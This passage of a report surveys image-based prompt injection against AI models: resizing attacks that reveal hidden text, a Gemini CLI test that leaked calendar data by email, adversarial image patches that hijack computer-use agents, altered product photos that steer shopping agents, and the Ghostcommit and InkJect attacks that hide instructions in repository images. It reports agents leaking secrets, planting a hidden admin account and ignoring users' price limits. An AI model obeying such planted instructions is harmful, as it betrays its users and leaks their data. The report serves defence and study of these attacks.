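Zhao and colleagues built a detector on that idea. A model reads each upload at full size and in nine smaller versions, and the detector rejects the picture if the smaller versions consistently contain text that the full-size one does not. On 70 attack pictures, the detector reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the researchers adapted the attack to the detector, it still reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15%.

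The detector rejected none of 70 harmless pictures, but with a sample that small, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 4% (3/70). At that rate, a platform would reject about 40,000 of every million harmless uploads. The detector also needs ten model readings per picture, which would be expensive for a large platform.

An approach that needs less computing works for pictures that exploit skipped pixels. The altered pixels lie at regular intervals, which a platform can work out from its own resizer. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, looked for the resulting pattern and detected every attack that replaced the whole smaller picture and 90% of those that changed only a small area. A second approach, which compares the pixels directly, caught at least three quarters of the small changes.

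Attackers who knew about the pattern search could evade it, but the direct comparison still worked, so the researchers recommend using both. A written instruction might cover only part of a picture, so the lower rates are more relevant here. The pattern search would probably miss Zhao and colleagues' pictures because those pictures do not rely on regularly spaced pixels.

An ordinary OCR filter can also help if it scans the smaller version of the image that the model receives. It may find no text in the original upload.

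### From a misread picture to a data leak

Resizing explains how the instruction reached the model in the Gemini CLI test. The leak also depended on the software around the model.

| Condition | In the test | If it had been absent |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The model could read the user's calendar through Zapier | The model would have had no calendar data to send |
| A way to send data out | The model could send email through Zapier | The data would not have reached the attacker |
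| Automatic approval | The setup approved every tool call | The user could have refused |
| No preview | The user never saw the smaller picture | The user could have noticed the instruction |

A leak is impossible if the system has no access to private data or no way to send data out, whereas a preview or a request for approval only gives the user a chance to prevent one. A way to send data out can be easy to overlook, like the chat window that loaded external images in Rehberger's 2023 demonstration.

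A moderation model that returns only a verdict usually has no way to send data out. The risk is greater if a business connects the same model to customer records and email, even if it processes pictures in the same way.

### Who turned on automatic approval

Gemini CLI connects to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to tools. As of November 2026, its documentation describes a "trust" setting that skips all confirmations for a connected service and is off by default. According to Trail of Bits, Zapier's default configuration turned this setting on, so a user who accepted that configuration could lose the confirmations without deliberately choosing to.

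It is hard to blame only one company because Google's program allowed a single setting to remove every confirmation, Zapier's configuration used that setting, and the model followed text in a picture. One sample configuration in Google's documentation also turns the setting on, so a developer who copies it gets automatic approval.

Google generally treats this kind of result as a security problem. Its reward programme for finding faults in its AI products, launched in October 2025, covers prompt injections that send a summary of someone's email to an attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. SC Media reported that Google, commenting on a different flaw that it fixed in July 2025, described sandboxing, which restricts what a program can do on a computer, as central to Gemini CLI's security. A sandbox on the user's computer would probably not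 have stopped the calendar leak, because the data left through a service that the user had connected.

Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* describes another safeguard, in place by August 2026. The program does not connect to MCP services when a user works in a folder they have not marked as trusted. This would block the Zapier route in those folders, but not in a trusted folder with automatic approval turned on.

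No one is known to have publicly retested the six products in 2026, or to have fixed this weakness in them that year. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports success rates of 87% to 91% for a related attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the tests used only 20 images and the paper's abstract gives 84.5%.

### Limits, previews and confirmation

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If nothing shrinks the picture, the model receives the same pixels the person sees, which removes the cause of the problem. But many phone photographs are several thousand pixels wide, and a shop or social network that rejected them would lose legitimate uploads. The limit must also suit every system that handles the picture, because a platform may leave it at its original size and then send it to a model provider that shrinks it.

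Trail of Bits advises developers who must shrink images to show users the version that the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead, which could give users false confidence. A correct preview should work well against pictures like those in the company's tests, where the instruction becomes legible in the smaller copy. It would help less with faint text that a model can read but a hurried user overlooks. The company did not measure how often users notice anything.

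When a platform checks millions of uploads automatically, no one looks at a preview of each resized image. But the platform can save the resized copy that the model received and show it to staff when they review a disputed decision. Staff who see only the original may find nothing in it to explain an odd decision.

Requiring confirmation for sensitive actions is the strongest of these defences because it does not depend on how the attacker hid the instruction. If Gemini CLI had asked the user before sending the email, the user could have stopped the leak even though the model had already followed the hidden instruction. The request has to show what data the model is about to send and to whom, because a user could easily approve a vague question about using Zapier by mistake.

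Users can also weaken this protection over time. Gemini CLI lets them approve an action once, always allow a particular tool, or always allow every tool from a service. Someone who chooses the last option to avoid repeated questions is about as exposed as the test setup was. Confirmation systems can also have faults. In separate work, Trail of Bits bypassed the human approval step for running commands in three agent platforms.

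Giving the model fewer tools leaves users with fewer actions to confirm. Gemini CLI lets users choose which of a service's tools the model can use, so someone who only wants help with their schedule could include the calendar and leave out email. They would still need to check the model's calendar actions, since an invitation to an outside address can also carry data.

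## A posted picture that takes over a computer-using assistant

In the calendar test, the user had to upload the attacker's picture. Agents that operate a computer can take in strangers' pictures without an upload, because they navigate by taking screenshots and their models process everything on the screen, including social media posts. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested in *MIP against Agent* whether one such picture could make an agent run a harmful command during an unrelated task.

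A malicious image patch (MIP) is a part of the screen, such as the picture in a post or the middle of a wallpaper, to which an attacker has added an adversarial perturbation.

### From post to action

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet while a social network is open beside it. The agent takes a screenshot, and a program called a screen parser draws numbered boxes around the buttons, icons and text and lists what each one is. The vision-language model receives the marked screenshot, the list, the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and notes on earlier steps. It then writes its next action in a fixed format, and other software carries it out as mouse clicks, keystrokes or program commands.

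That software runs whatever the model writes in the right format. The researchers therefore computed pictures that made the model write a complete harmful program, token for token. They had found that attacks that only steer an agent towards a harmful goal often fail, because the agent can't work out the necessary commands itself.

The abstract gives data theft as an example, but the experiments used two simpler actions, overloading the computer's memory and opening a pornographic website. Data theft requires access to private data and an outgoing connection, and an agent that controls a whole desktop would often have both.

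### New requests and new screens

The team tested models from Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision family, released in 2024, in Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's test environment for agents that operate Windows. The altered picture was either part of a wallpaper or the first post in a Bluesky feed, and it filled about a seventh of the screen. An attempt succeeded only if the model's output matched the intended program exactly, a much stricter test than in some caption studies, which accept a loose resemblance.

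Pictures calculated for a single request and a single screenshot always worked on that pair. They still worked in 31% to 66% of attempts with other requests when the model chose its words with the usual randomness. They never worked with other screenshots, so moving a few desktop icons was enough to stop the attack.

The researchers then calculated each picture using 12 requests and 12 screenshots together and tested it on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots. They also tried a different screen parser, which changes the boxes and descriptions that the model receives. The table gives results both for always choosing the most likely next token and for drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities.

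| Picture and action | New requests and screens: most likely tokens | New requests and screens: random draw | New parser as well: most likely tokens | New parser as well: random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper, overloads memory | 100% | 89% | 59% | 36% |
| Wallpaper, opens website | 100% | 90% | 40% | 24% |
| Post, overloads memory | 100% | 75% | 62% | 29% |
| Post, opens website | 100% | 84% | 98% | 71% |

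The program that opens the website is 52 tokens long, and the probabilities of the tokens multiply, so a success rate of 90% means that the model gave each correct token a probability of about

0.90^(1/52) ≈ 0.998

The picture almost completely determined the output of the model it was made for, even though the model also received thousands of tokens of ordinary text.

In these tests the agent saw the picture at its first step. A real agent would more often see it partway through a task, with notes on earlier steps in its context. The team therefore asked an agent to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky, let it navigate there on its own, and then put the picture into the screenshot. On screens left out of the calculation, the two posts succeeded 67% and 42% of the time when the agent chose the most likely tokens, and 45% and 38% when it drew tokens at random. The last two figures matter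 less, because with that much randomness the agent reached the website in only one run out of five.

### What the attacker needed

The attacker needed a complete copy of the agent's model, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone can download Llama's weights, but those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models are not public.

A single picture can work on several models if the attacker has all of them. The team calculated one picture on three Llama models, and it worked on each in at least nine out of ten attempts. It failed on a fourth model, an earlier version of one of the three that Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jailbreak pictures sometimes transferred between models this closely related, but a picture that must produce an exact program is harder to transfer than one that only needs to produce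 a harmful answer in any wording. If the fourth model had given each of the program's 33 tokens a probability of 80%, the whole program would have appeared in about one attempt in 1,600 (0.8³³ ≈ 0.0006).

Aichberger and colleagues inserted the pictures directly into screenshots instead of posting them, so the pictures did not have to survive a platform's compression. The team allowed for the agent's own resizing but not for a social network's re-encoding, which might weaken these pictures as compression weakened the tone-changing ones. They list recompression, blurring and random cropping as possible defences and warn that these could also make an agent worse at reading the screen, but they measure neither effect. The success rates therefore apply to a picture that reaches the screen unchanged and to an agent with its standard instructions, which the team kept the same throughout.

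The paper argues that even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers if agents became as popular as chatbots. The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows the actual rate, which depends heavily on how many people run agents on models that attackers can copy. The paper also describes the attack as the first demonstration of a computer worm for such agents, since a hijacked agent could repost the picture for other agents to see. But neither of the two tested actions posted anything, and the researchers leave experiments on spreading to future work, so the worm is plausible but untested.

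### Why the platform would let it through

Unlike an attack on a moderation model, this one can succeed even when the platform's verdict is correct, because a landscape with slightly altered pixels breaks no content rule. The picture matches no banned fingerprint, and OCR finds no words in it. The attack is also harder to detect because such patterns transfer weakly between models. A pattern calculated for Llama would probably not affect the platform's own model, which would describe an ordinary landscape.

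A platform could run uploads through the open models that agents commonly use and look for strange output. But it would also have to imitate the agent's prompt and screen, and repeat the work for every model, which seems impractical for millions of pictures a day. Re-encoding uploads may be the most useful protection platforms already provide, though they do it for other reasons.

The victim is someone whose agent happened to have the post on its screen. They did not upload or choose the picture and may not have looked at it. In the wallpaper version, however, the user has to install the attacker's picture. A preview of what the model receives would not help much, since the user and the agent see the same harmless-looking post. Other users would have no reason to report it. If the agent then opened a pornographic website during a spreadsheet task, its owner would probably blame the agent.

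### What the laboratories test

The Llama models were small and already old by late 2026, and AI companies have since worked hard to protect their agents from prompt injection. But in December 2025 OpenAI warned that the problem was unlikely to disappear soon for its Atlas browser, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, refining its attacks as it went. The browser test made 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios, using attacks from earlier work against an older Claude model. The table shows results with the models' reasoning turned on and without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products.

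| Model | Computer use: successful attempts | Computer use: scenarios with a success | Browser: successful attempts | Browser: scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 |

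Fable 5.1's browser result partly reflects other models, because an earlier Claude model answers when Fable 5.1's filters for dangerous cyber or biology content block a request. This happened in 16% of the browser attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports results on a shared benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The benchmark contains about 1,800 attacks from public competitions and covers coding, other tool use and computer use. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 8.5% of cases against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a nearly identical set of attacks, Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1 overall but 4.1% for computer use alone, so agents that operate a screen were still the easiest to attack. Both companies have since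 released newer models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

These tests include instructions in images only in a limited sense. Anthropic says that its browser agents see the attacks "via screenshots or page reads", so a model sometimes receives the injected words as pixels. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions pictures with altered pixels when describing its prompt injection tests. In OpenAI's separate image test, the user makes a forbidden request by combining text and an image, and no outsider plants instructions.

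The low rates from 2026 therefore do not show that the attack from 2025 has stopped working. Aichberger and colleagues had the model's weights and could calculate a picture that produced an exact output, while the laboratories' attackers had to find something that a closed model would obey. Keeping the weights secret blocks the direct version of the picture attack. Training against written injections might also help, since text-only defences worked against Rando and colleagues' jailbreak pictures. A laboratory could settle the question for its own models by running the picture attack on them internally, since it has the weights.

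### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An early 2026 result shows how far real tests can depart from this. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. From that rate, the formula predicts 86% after 10 attempts and almost 100% after 200. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some scenarios were evidently easy to attack while in others every attempt failed, a difference that an average over all attempts hides.

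For a posted picture, the success rate after many attempts is often the more relevant figure. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are targeting and risk detection if they keep trying. But anyone can subscribe to a consumer agent, make the failed attempts on their own computer, and post only the version that worked. The attacker then gets another attempt, at no extra cost, each time a user's agent captures the post. If a post succeeded as often as the attacks on Fable 5.1 in the computer-use test (2 in 2,800) and 100,000 agents captured it, about 71 of them would follow its instructions.

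The rates also depend on the attacker. At launch, Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, The Decoder reported. By September, after Anthropic had added 670 newer attacks and nine scenarios to its reported results, the rate was 4.8%. In a separate coding test, the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9% after Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers that attacker unrealistically strong because it trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The companies have not published a comparable result for computer use.

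Checks on the agent's actions could work even when nobody can detect the picture. Aichberger and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a separate program that sees only the user's request and the proposed action, so that no picture can influence it. Anthropic's "auto mode" includes a related safeguard, a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, along with a filter that looks for injected instructions in what the agent reads. With auto mode on, no browser attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. Attacks could still succeed in up to about 3% of similar scenarios (3/110), and the result covers only the kinds of attack that Anthropic included.

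## Product photographs aimed at shopping assistants

A seller who wants to mislead a shopping agent has an easier task than an attacker who wants to take over a computer. The agent only has to choose that seller's offer while doing what its user asked, such as buying a watch, rather than run a harmful program. A check on the agent's actions would probably allow the purchase, because the user did want a watch.

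Any merchant can upload product pictures and earns money directly if one changes a shopping assistant's recommendation in the merchant's favor. However, the picture must pass the marketplace's review and look normal to human customers while still influencing their agents. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that altered watch pictures could reverse a recommendation, but they did not show how often this would work. Other studies have since measured success rates across many product pages.

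### How marketplaces use these models

Mercari, a Japanese marketplace with more than 20 million monthly users, processes the photo in each new listing with an image encoder. When a shopper views an item, the system finds listings with similar photos, removes those with very different prices, and ranks the rest by category. *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (Yada, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test in which shoppers clicked on these recommendations 50% more often than on those from an older encoder. The encoder produces no text, so it can't follow a hidden instruction. A seller might still mislead it by subtly altering a photo's pixels, so that the listing appears beside products it doesn't resemble, but Mercari's engineers did not test this.

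eBay has adapted models that answer in text. Nulli, Orshulevich and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale*, describe one task in which a model reads brands, ingredients and warning labels from listing photos to help check compliance with regulations. On a test with 1,000 items, their largest model found about 52% of the details, and 71% of its answers were correct. A smaller model did better when it also received close-up crops of the areas with text or numbers. Such crops would probably make small hidden writing easier to read too.

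Tencent trains its shopping models to audit listings. A model receives a listing's title, pictures and product details along with the platform's rules, and decides whether the listing complies. Tencent uses these models in its WeChat app for catalogue management, product search and livestream shopping. *WeMM-Ecom* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest version scored 93.0 out of 100 for detecting prohibited goods and 87.4 for noticing that a picture and title don't match. These scores come from test sets, so they don't show how well the models would review live listings.

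Sellers already adapt their listings to get past automated review. For *EVADE-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Alibaba, collected 13,961 pictures from Chinese listings for weight-loss products, health supplements and similar goods. Sellers in these categories split words, use euphemisms, or crop and distort pictures to make claims that advertising rules forbid. The team tested whether AI models could identify the type of violation. Under the more lenient scoring, which required only one correct category, the best model, Claude 3.7, was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for human experts. The team had removed pictures on which all its models agreed, so these rates apply to difficult cases, and newer models may do better. The claims were meant for human customers, but a merchant who tests what gets past a filter could also test what attracts a shopping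 assistant.

### Ignoring a price limit

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested whether an altered picture could make a shopping agent ignore a price it could read. They built 200 shopping scenes modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with a cheap product ($10 to $50) and an expensive one ($200 to $2,000). They altered only the expensive product's picture. The user set a clear price constraint, such as asking for the cheapest item, and the attack succeeded if the agent chose the expensive product.

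| Agent or model | Unaltered picture | Visible "best deal" label | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 4% | 32% | 82% |
| AppAgent | 4% | not reported | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 19% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 15% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 13% | 35% |

The first two are agents that operate phone apps. They ran on open models, so the researchers could use the models' inner workings to calculate the changes. The other three are closed models from 2024, so the researchers calculated the changes on open models instead. The closed models only had to choose where to click on a single screenshot, so the test did not cover the other steps of a purchase.

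With two products in each scene, an agent that chose at random would pick the expensive one half the time. The altered picture may therefore have produced the rates of 35% to 41% by making the closed models' choices more random, without steering them toward the product. Random choice can't explain the 82% rate, and random noise of the same strength raised the rate on Mobile-Agent-v2 only from 4% to 7%.

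Qian and Kang also read the agents' written reasoning for some of the successful attacks. In 45% of these cases the agent mentioned the high price but still described the product as basic or good value. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it attributed a neighbouring product's price to the target. The researchers caution that these explanations may be rationalisations and do not prove how the attack works.

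The attack also requires information that an ordinary merchant lacks. The researchers designed each picture to make the assistant click a particular place on the screen, so the attacker must have the screenshot or know the page layout well enough to predict where the product will appear. On a real site, the product's position depends on the customer's search, their screen and the competing listings. Qian and Kang acknowledge that their attacker is stronger than a merchant who only uploads a picture, and that changes to the page could reduce the success rate.

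The best single defence tested was a separate check of the user's constraints before the agent acted. It reduced the attack's success rate on Mobile-Agent-v2 from 82% to 12%, whereas JPEG compression reduced it only to 72%. However, the check also lowered the agent's accuracy with unaltered pictures from 96% to 88%. Where a shop gives its prices as ordinary page text, a simple program could compare them with the user's limit without using the picture. This would not work for a request such as "find me a nice watch", which sets no price limit.

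### When the seller doesn't know the page

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows where the product will appear. Their test shop displayed five products of the same kind. The altered picture could be in any position, and the competing products were chosen at random. The attack changes the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the next token. It concentrates these weights on the seller's picture, so the other products have less influence on the choice.

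Across four open models, the agent chose the seller's product 83.7% of the time when its picture was altered and 20.7% when it was not. A visible written instruction to choose the product worked only 35.5% of the time. In a harder test with eight holiday rentals, where the listings also showed prices and ratings, the altered picture raised the average selection rate from 11.2% to 50.5%.

This attacker needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. The pictures worked about as well on three models that other developers had made by training the attacked models further, but much less well on a fourth. A company that builds a shopping agent on an open model may therefore be exposed to the same attack. The pictures had little or no effect on two small closed models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fits the earlier evidence that patterns tuned to one model's internal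 workings work poorly on others.

### Changing the words as well

A merchant also controls the product description. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025), by Jiang, Bai and colleagues at Stony Brook University and Amazon Web Services, studies an attacker with roughly a merchant's powers. The attacker could edit only one listing's picture and text and could not see inside the model, but could try different versions and see which product the agent chose. A language model rewrote the description in small steps, without adding false claims, while the researchers perturbed the picture to match the new wording.

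Each page showed eight products that matched the user's request, so a random choice would pick the attacker's product 12.5% of the time. The researchers compared their method with an older picture attack and with a cruder text attack that adds superlatives to the description. The table shows how often the agent chose the attacker's product in 100 shopping trials per model.

| Model | Older picture attack | Superlatives | Rewritten text | Rewritten text and altered picture |
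|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 70% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 20% | 57% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 11% | 28% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 14% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

The combined attack had the highest rate on every model, but often by very little. For a rate p measured in n trials, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 100, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish between the three text-based attacks on GPT-4.1. Altering the picture as well as rewriting the text raised the success rate by 1 to 8 points over rewriting the text alone.

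In a separate test, the researchers altered only the picture, to suggest a popular search term such as a material or brand. This raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 chose the product from 11.8% to 18.8%, and the rate for Qwen2.5-VL from 6.5% to 25.3%. A seller whose customers use GPT-4.1 would therefore gain far more from improving the description than from altering the picture.

The subtler attack was much harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that one of the eight products was manipulated and asked which one. It identified the listings with superlatives 97% to 98% of the time, but those with rewritten text and altered pictures only 26%. A marketplace would have a harder task, since it wouldn't know whether a page contained a manipulated listing.

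### Pictures that look better to everyone

Sellers can also influence models with changes that anyone can see. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make 400 pictures more appealing while keeping the main subject recognisable. The pictures showed products, houses, hotels and job candidates, 100 of each. Nine models then chose between pairs of pictures. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to identify choices that depended on position.

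A single round of editing raised a picture's chance of being chosen by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Two of the three methods for refining the edits often added another 10 to 30 points. The edited product pictures tended to show the item in a home, in attractive light or in someone's hands, and some showed what was inside.

People responded in much the same way as the models. In a study with 154 participants, the original pictures won about 30% of their comparisons, those edited once won 56% to 62%, and the final versions won 62% to 68%. A model that prefers the edited picture may therefore be making the same choice a human shopper would.

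The edited pictures were flattering but not always accurate. A new background for a coffee machine doesn't mislead the buyer, but some edits to hotel pictures added luxury furniture and textiles that a guest would not find in the real room. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the edits could change minor features and amenities, so choosing the edited version might be partly rational. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better presentation from that of appearing to offer more.

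Cherep and colleagues point out that sellers may discover what works on models without meaning to exploit them. A merchant who tries several photographs and keeps the one that sells best is doing ordinary marketing. If many buyers are agents, this will gradually favour photographs that agents respond to, even if the merchant never learns why one photograph did better.

### Where advertising ends

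Some of these cases are clearly deceptive. An altered picture that makes an agent mistake a cheap watch for a Rolex misleads the agent about the product, just as a false photograph would mislead a customer. The picture of the furnished hotel room is deceptive too, although everyone can see it.

The attention attack makes the agent give competing products too little weight. It is harder to classify because it can work without giving the agent false information about the seller's product. Bright packaging can affect people similarly, but shoppers can see the packaging and allow for it, whereas neither they nor rival sellers are likely to notice the altered pixels.

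A marketplace could therefore ban hidden content in listings that is meant to influence software. The ban would cover altered pixels and text that customers can't see, such as the hidden text on the scam page for "military glasses". Visible photographs would remain subject to the usual rules on truthful advertising. The ban would not cover Jiang and colleagues' rewritten descriptions, which customers can read. A rule against those would be hard to distinguish from a rule against good copywriting, so the companies that build agents are better able to address the problem, by making their models less sensitive to wording.

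Enforcing the rule requires a test that doesn't depend on the seller's intentions. A marketplace could have an agent shop on a page with the uploaded picture, then on the same page with a cleaned copy that looks the same to people but has lost its finest pixel detail. The effect of that detail is

shift = (share of runs choosing the product with the uploaded picture) − (share with the cleaned copy)

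For an honest photograph, the shift should be close to zero. If cleaning removed the whole effect of Seip and Hein's attack, the shift would be 63 percentage points (83.7 − 20.7), and ten runs with each picture would usually be enough to reveal it. Detecting the 7-point effect of altered pictures on GPT-4.1 would take about 400 runs with each picture for an 80% chance of success. That is too many runs for every listing, but a marketplace could start with products that agents buy unusually often.

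The test could still miss a picture altered for a different model from the one the marketplace uses. Cleaning may also fail to remove the alteration, since Seip and Hein recovered much of the effect lost to JPEG compression by planning for the compression. A check for mismatches between picture and title, like the one Tencent trains its models to perform, might catch a cheap watch that a model mistakes for a Rolex, but it would not catch a picture altered only to draw the model's attention.

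Visible persuasion needs a different remedy. Cherep and colleagues used an image editor to even out the backgrounds and lighting of two competing pictures before a model chose between them. Three rounds reduced the advantage of the pictures edited to persuade more than one round did, but did not eliminate it. The models' choices also depended more often on the order of the pictures, which suggests that the pictures themselves gave less basis for choosing between them.

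## Pictures in code repositories, medical files and business documents

Marketplaces know that product pictures come from sellers with something to gain. Businesses have less reason to distrust pictures in their own work files, such as a customer's screenshot, a contractor's diagram or a scan from another clinic. Once a colleague saves such a picture in a project folder or a patient's record, it looks like any other file there. An AI assistant may open it weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from.

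Most of the evidence on ordinary office documents concerns text. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, from the security company Trend Micro, examines whether instructions hidden in Microsoft Office files can make an agent leak sensitive data, and lists images among other possible carriers. Walsh mentions hidden text in a US court filing. Researchers have tested pictures more directly in software development and medicine.

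### An instruction in a proposed code change

Programmers keep a project's files in a shared store called a repository, often on the website GitHub. Outsiders can usually propose changes to a public repository by submitting a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and merges or rejects. AI agents now help with much of this work. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, describes agents that sort incoming reports, review pull requests and write code. Most of these agents receive the raw text of a report, including parts that GitHub doesn't display, so an agent can read text that a maintainer doesn't see. An agent can also read text in a picture that the maintainer never opens.

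In July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City demonstrated an attack of this kind, which they named Ghostcommit. *AI Security Incident Case*, an account by the security company NSFOCUS, divides the attack into two stages. In the first, the attacker submits a pull request containing a PNG image and a text file of project conventions that coding agents read before they start work. The text file refers agents to the image, which contains the harmful instruction. Human reviewers tend to treat an image in a code change as decoration, and the AI review tools that NSFOCUS names, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, skip images by default.

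The second stage begins after the merge, when a developer asks a coding agent for routine code. In the demonstration, the agent read the conventions, opened the picture and copied the project's passwords and access keys into the new code, in a disguised form that secret-scanning software did not recognise. An attacker could therefore have collected them once the developer published the code. This was a researchers' demonstration, despite the word "incident" in NSFOCUS's title, and the company mentions no real victim.

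Chattopadhyay and Ediga also examined 6,480 recent pull requests in 300 of the most active public repositories. Of those that maintainers merged, 73% had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. This doesn't show how easily a stranger could get a change accepted, because regular contributors may submit many of the unreviewed changes. An attacker also has little need to hide an instruction in a picture if nobody reviews the change. Hiding it is more useful for changes like the other 27%, where a reviewer might notice the same instruction written as text.

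### The same model in three coding tools

The researchers tried the attack in three coding tools. Cursor and Antigravity leaked secrets with several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Anthropic's Claude Code refused with every model they tested, including Sonnet. The researchers concluded that the tool influenced the outcome more than the model did, according to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026).

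Sonnet was the model in all three tools, so its differing results show that the tool can change the outcome. A coding tool chooses which files to load, gives the model standing instructions and limits what it may do, so Sonnet received different input in each case. In Claude Code, Sonnet read the planted convention but declined to follow it, explaining that sending secrets out would be inappropriate. Since the convention did reach the model, something else in the setup, perhaps the standing instructions, made Sonnet more likely to refuse.

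It is less clear that the tool matters more than the model in general. Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models, so its test probably covered a narrower range of models than the tests of the other two tools. Neither Malwarebytes nor NSFOCUS says how many times the researchers ran each combination of tool and model, and an agent that refuses once may comply on another run.

Other results also suggest that the environment a model works in affects whether an attack succeeds. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the same attack often succeeded when the model worked through a graphical interface.

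However, Claude Code's refusals do not make it safe with every repository. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes an attack that Mozilla's security researchers aimed at agents such as Claude Code without using pictures. The repository contained ordinary-looking setup steps and no malicious code. When the agent followed the steps, it fetched code from the attacker's server and ran it, which gave the attacker control of the developer's computer. A model's judgment about harmful requests offered less protection here than in Ghostcommit, because the agent only had to complete a plausible setup task. In Ghostcommit, the model had to copy passwords into published code, which it can recognise as wrong.

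### What DeepKeep has and hasn't shown

On 1 July 2026, shortly before the Ghostcommit disclosure, the security company DeepKeep (2026) announced a similar attack, which it calls InkJect. A developer asks a model to build something using a public repository, and the model processes a picture there that contains a hidden instruction. In the one test the announcement describes, the developer asked the model to add a simple information page to a website. The model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker, without telling the developer.

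DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as affected. It says that success rates varied between the models, but its announcement gives neither the rates nor the number of attempts. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, a Russian news report based on DeepKeep's blog post, adds that all four models followed the instruction in both variants of the attack, one meant to hide the text from people and the other to defeat OCR. Neither source shows how reliable the attack is, because a model would count as affected whether it obeyed once in 50 attempts or 49 times.

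The company says it informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but the announcement quotes no response from either. The company sells products that protect against such attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. It also says researchers had published little more than one academic paper on this kind of attack, which is hard to reconcile with earlier work on instructions in pictures, including Riley Goodside's 2023 demonstration.

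DeepKeep claims that the models would have refused the same commands as ordinary text. If so, training against written injections protects models less well when the instructions are in an image. In Cisco's tests, by contrast, harmful requests from users generally worked better when typed. Both could be true, since Cisco studied users' own requests and DeepKeep studied instructions planted by an outsider. To support its claim, DeepKeep would need to publish how often each model obeyed the same instruction as text and as an image.

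Newer models have replaced all four. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded less than half as often against Claude Opus 5 at its launch as against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) also reports a 16.5% attack success rate for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any other company in that comparison. Businesses can't assume that all current models have improved equally, and these rates aren't specific to instructions in pictures.

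### Text in medical images

Hospitals regularly receive pictures made elsewhere, for instance when an outside radiologist supplies a scan on a disc or through a server. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Nature Communications, 2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested whether text added to such pictures could make a model overlook cancer.

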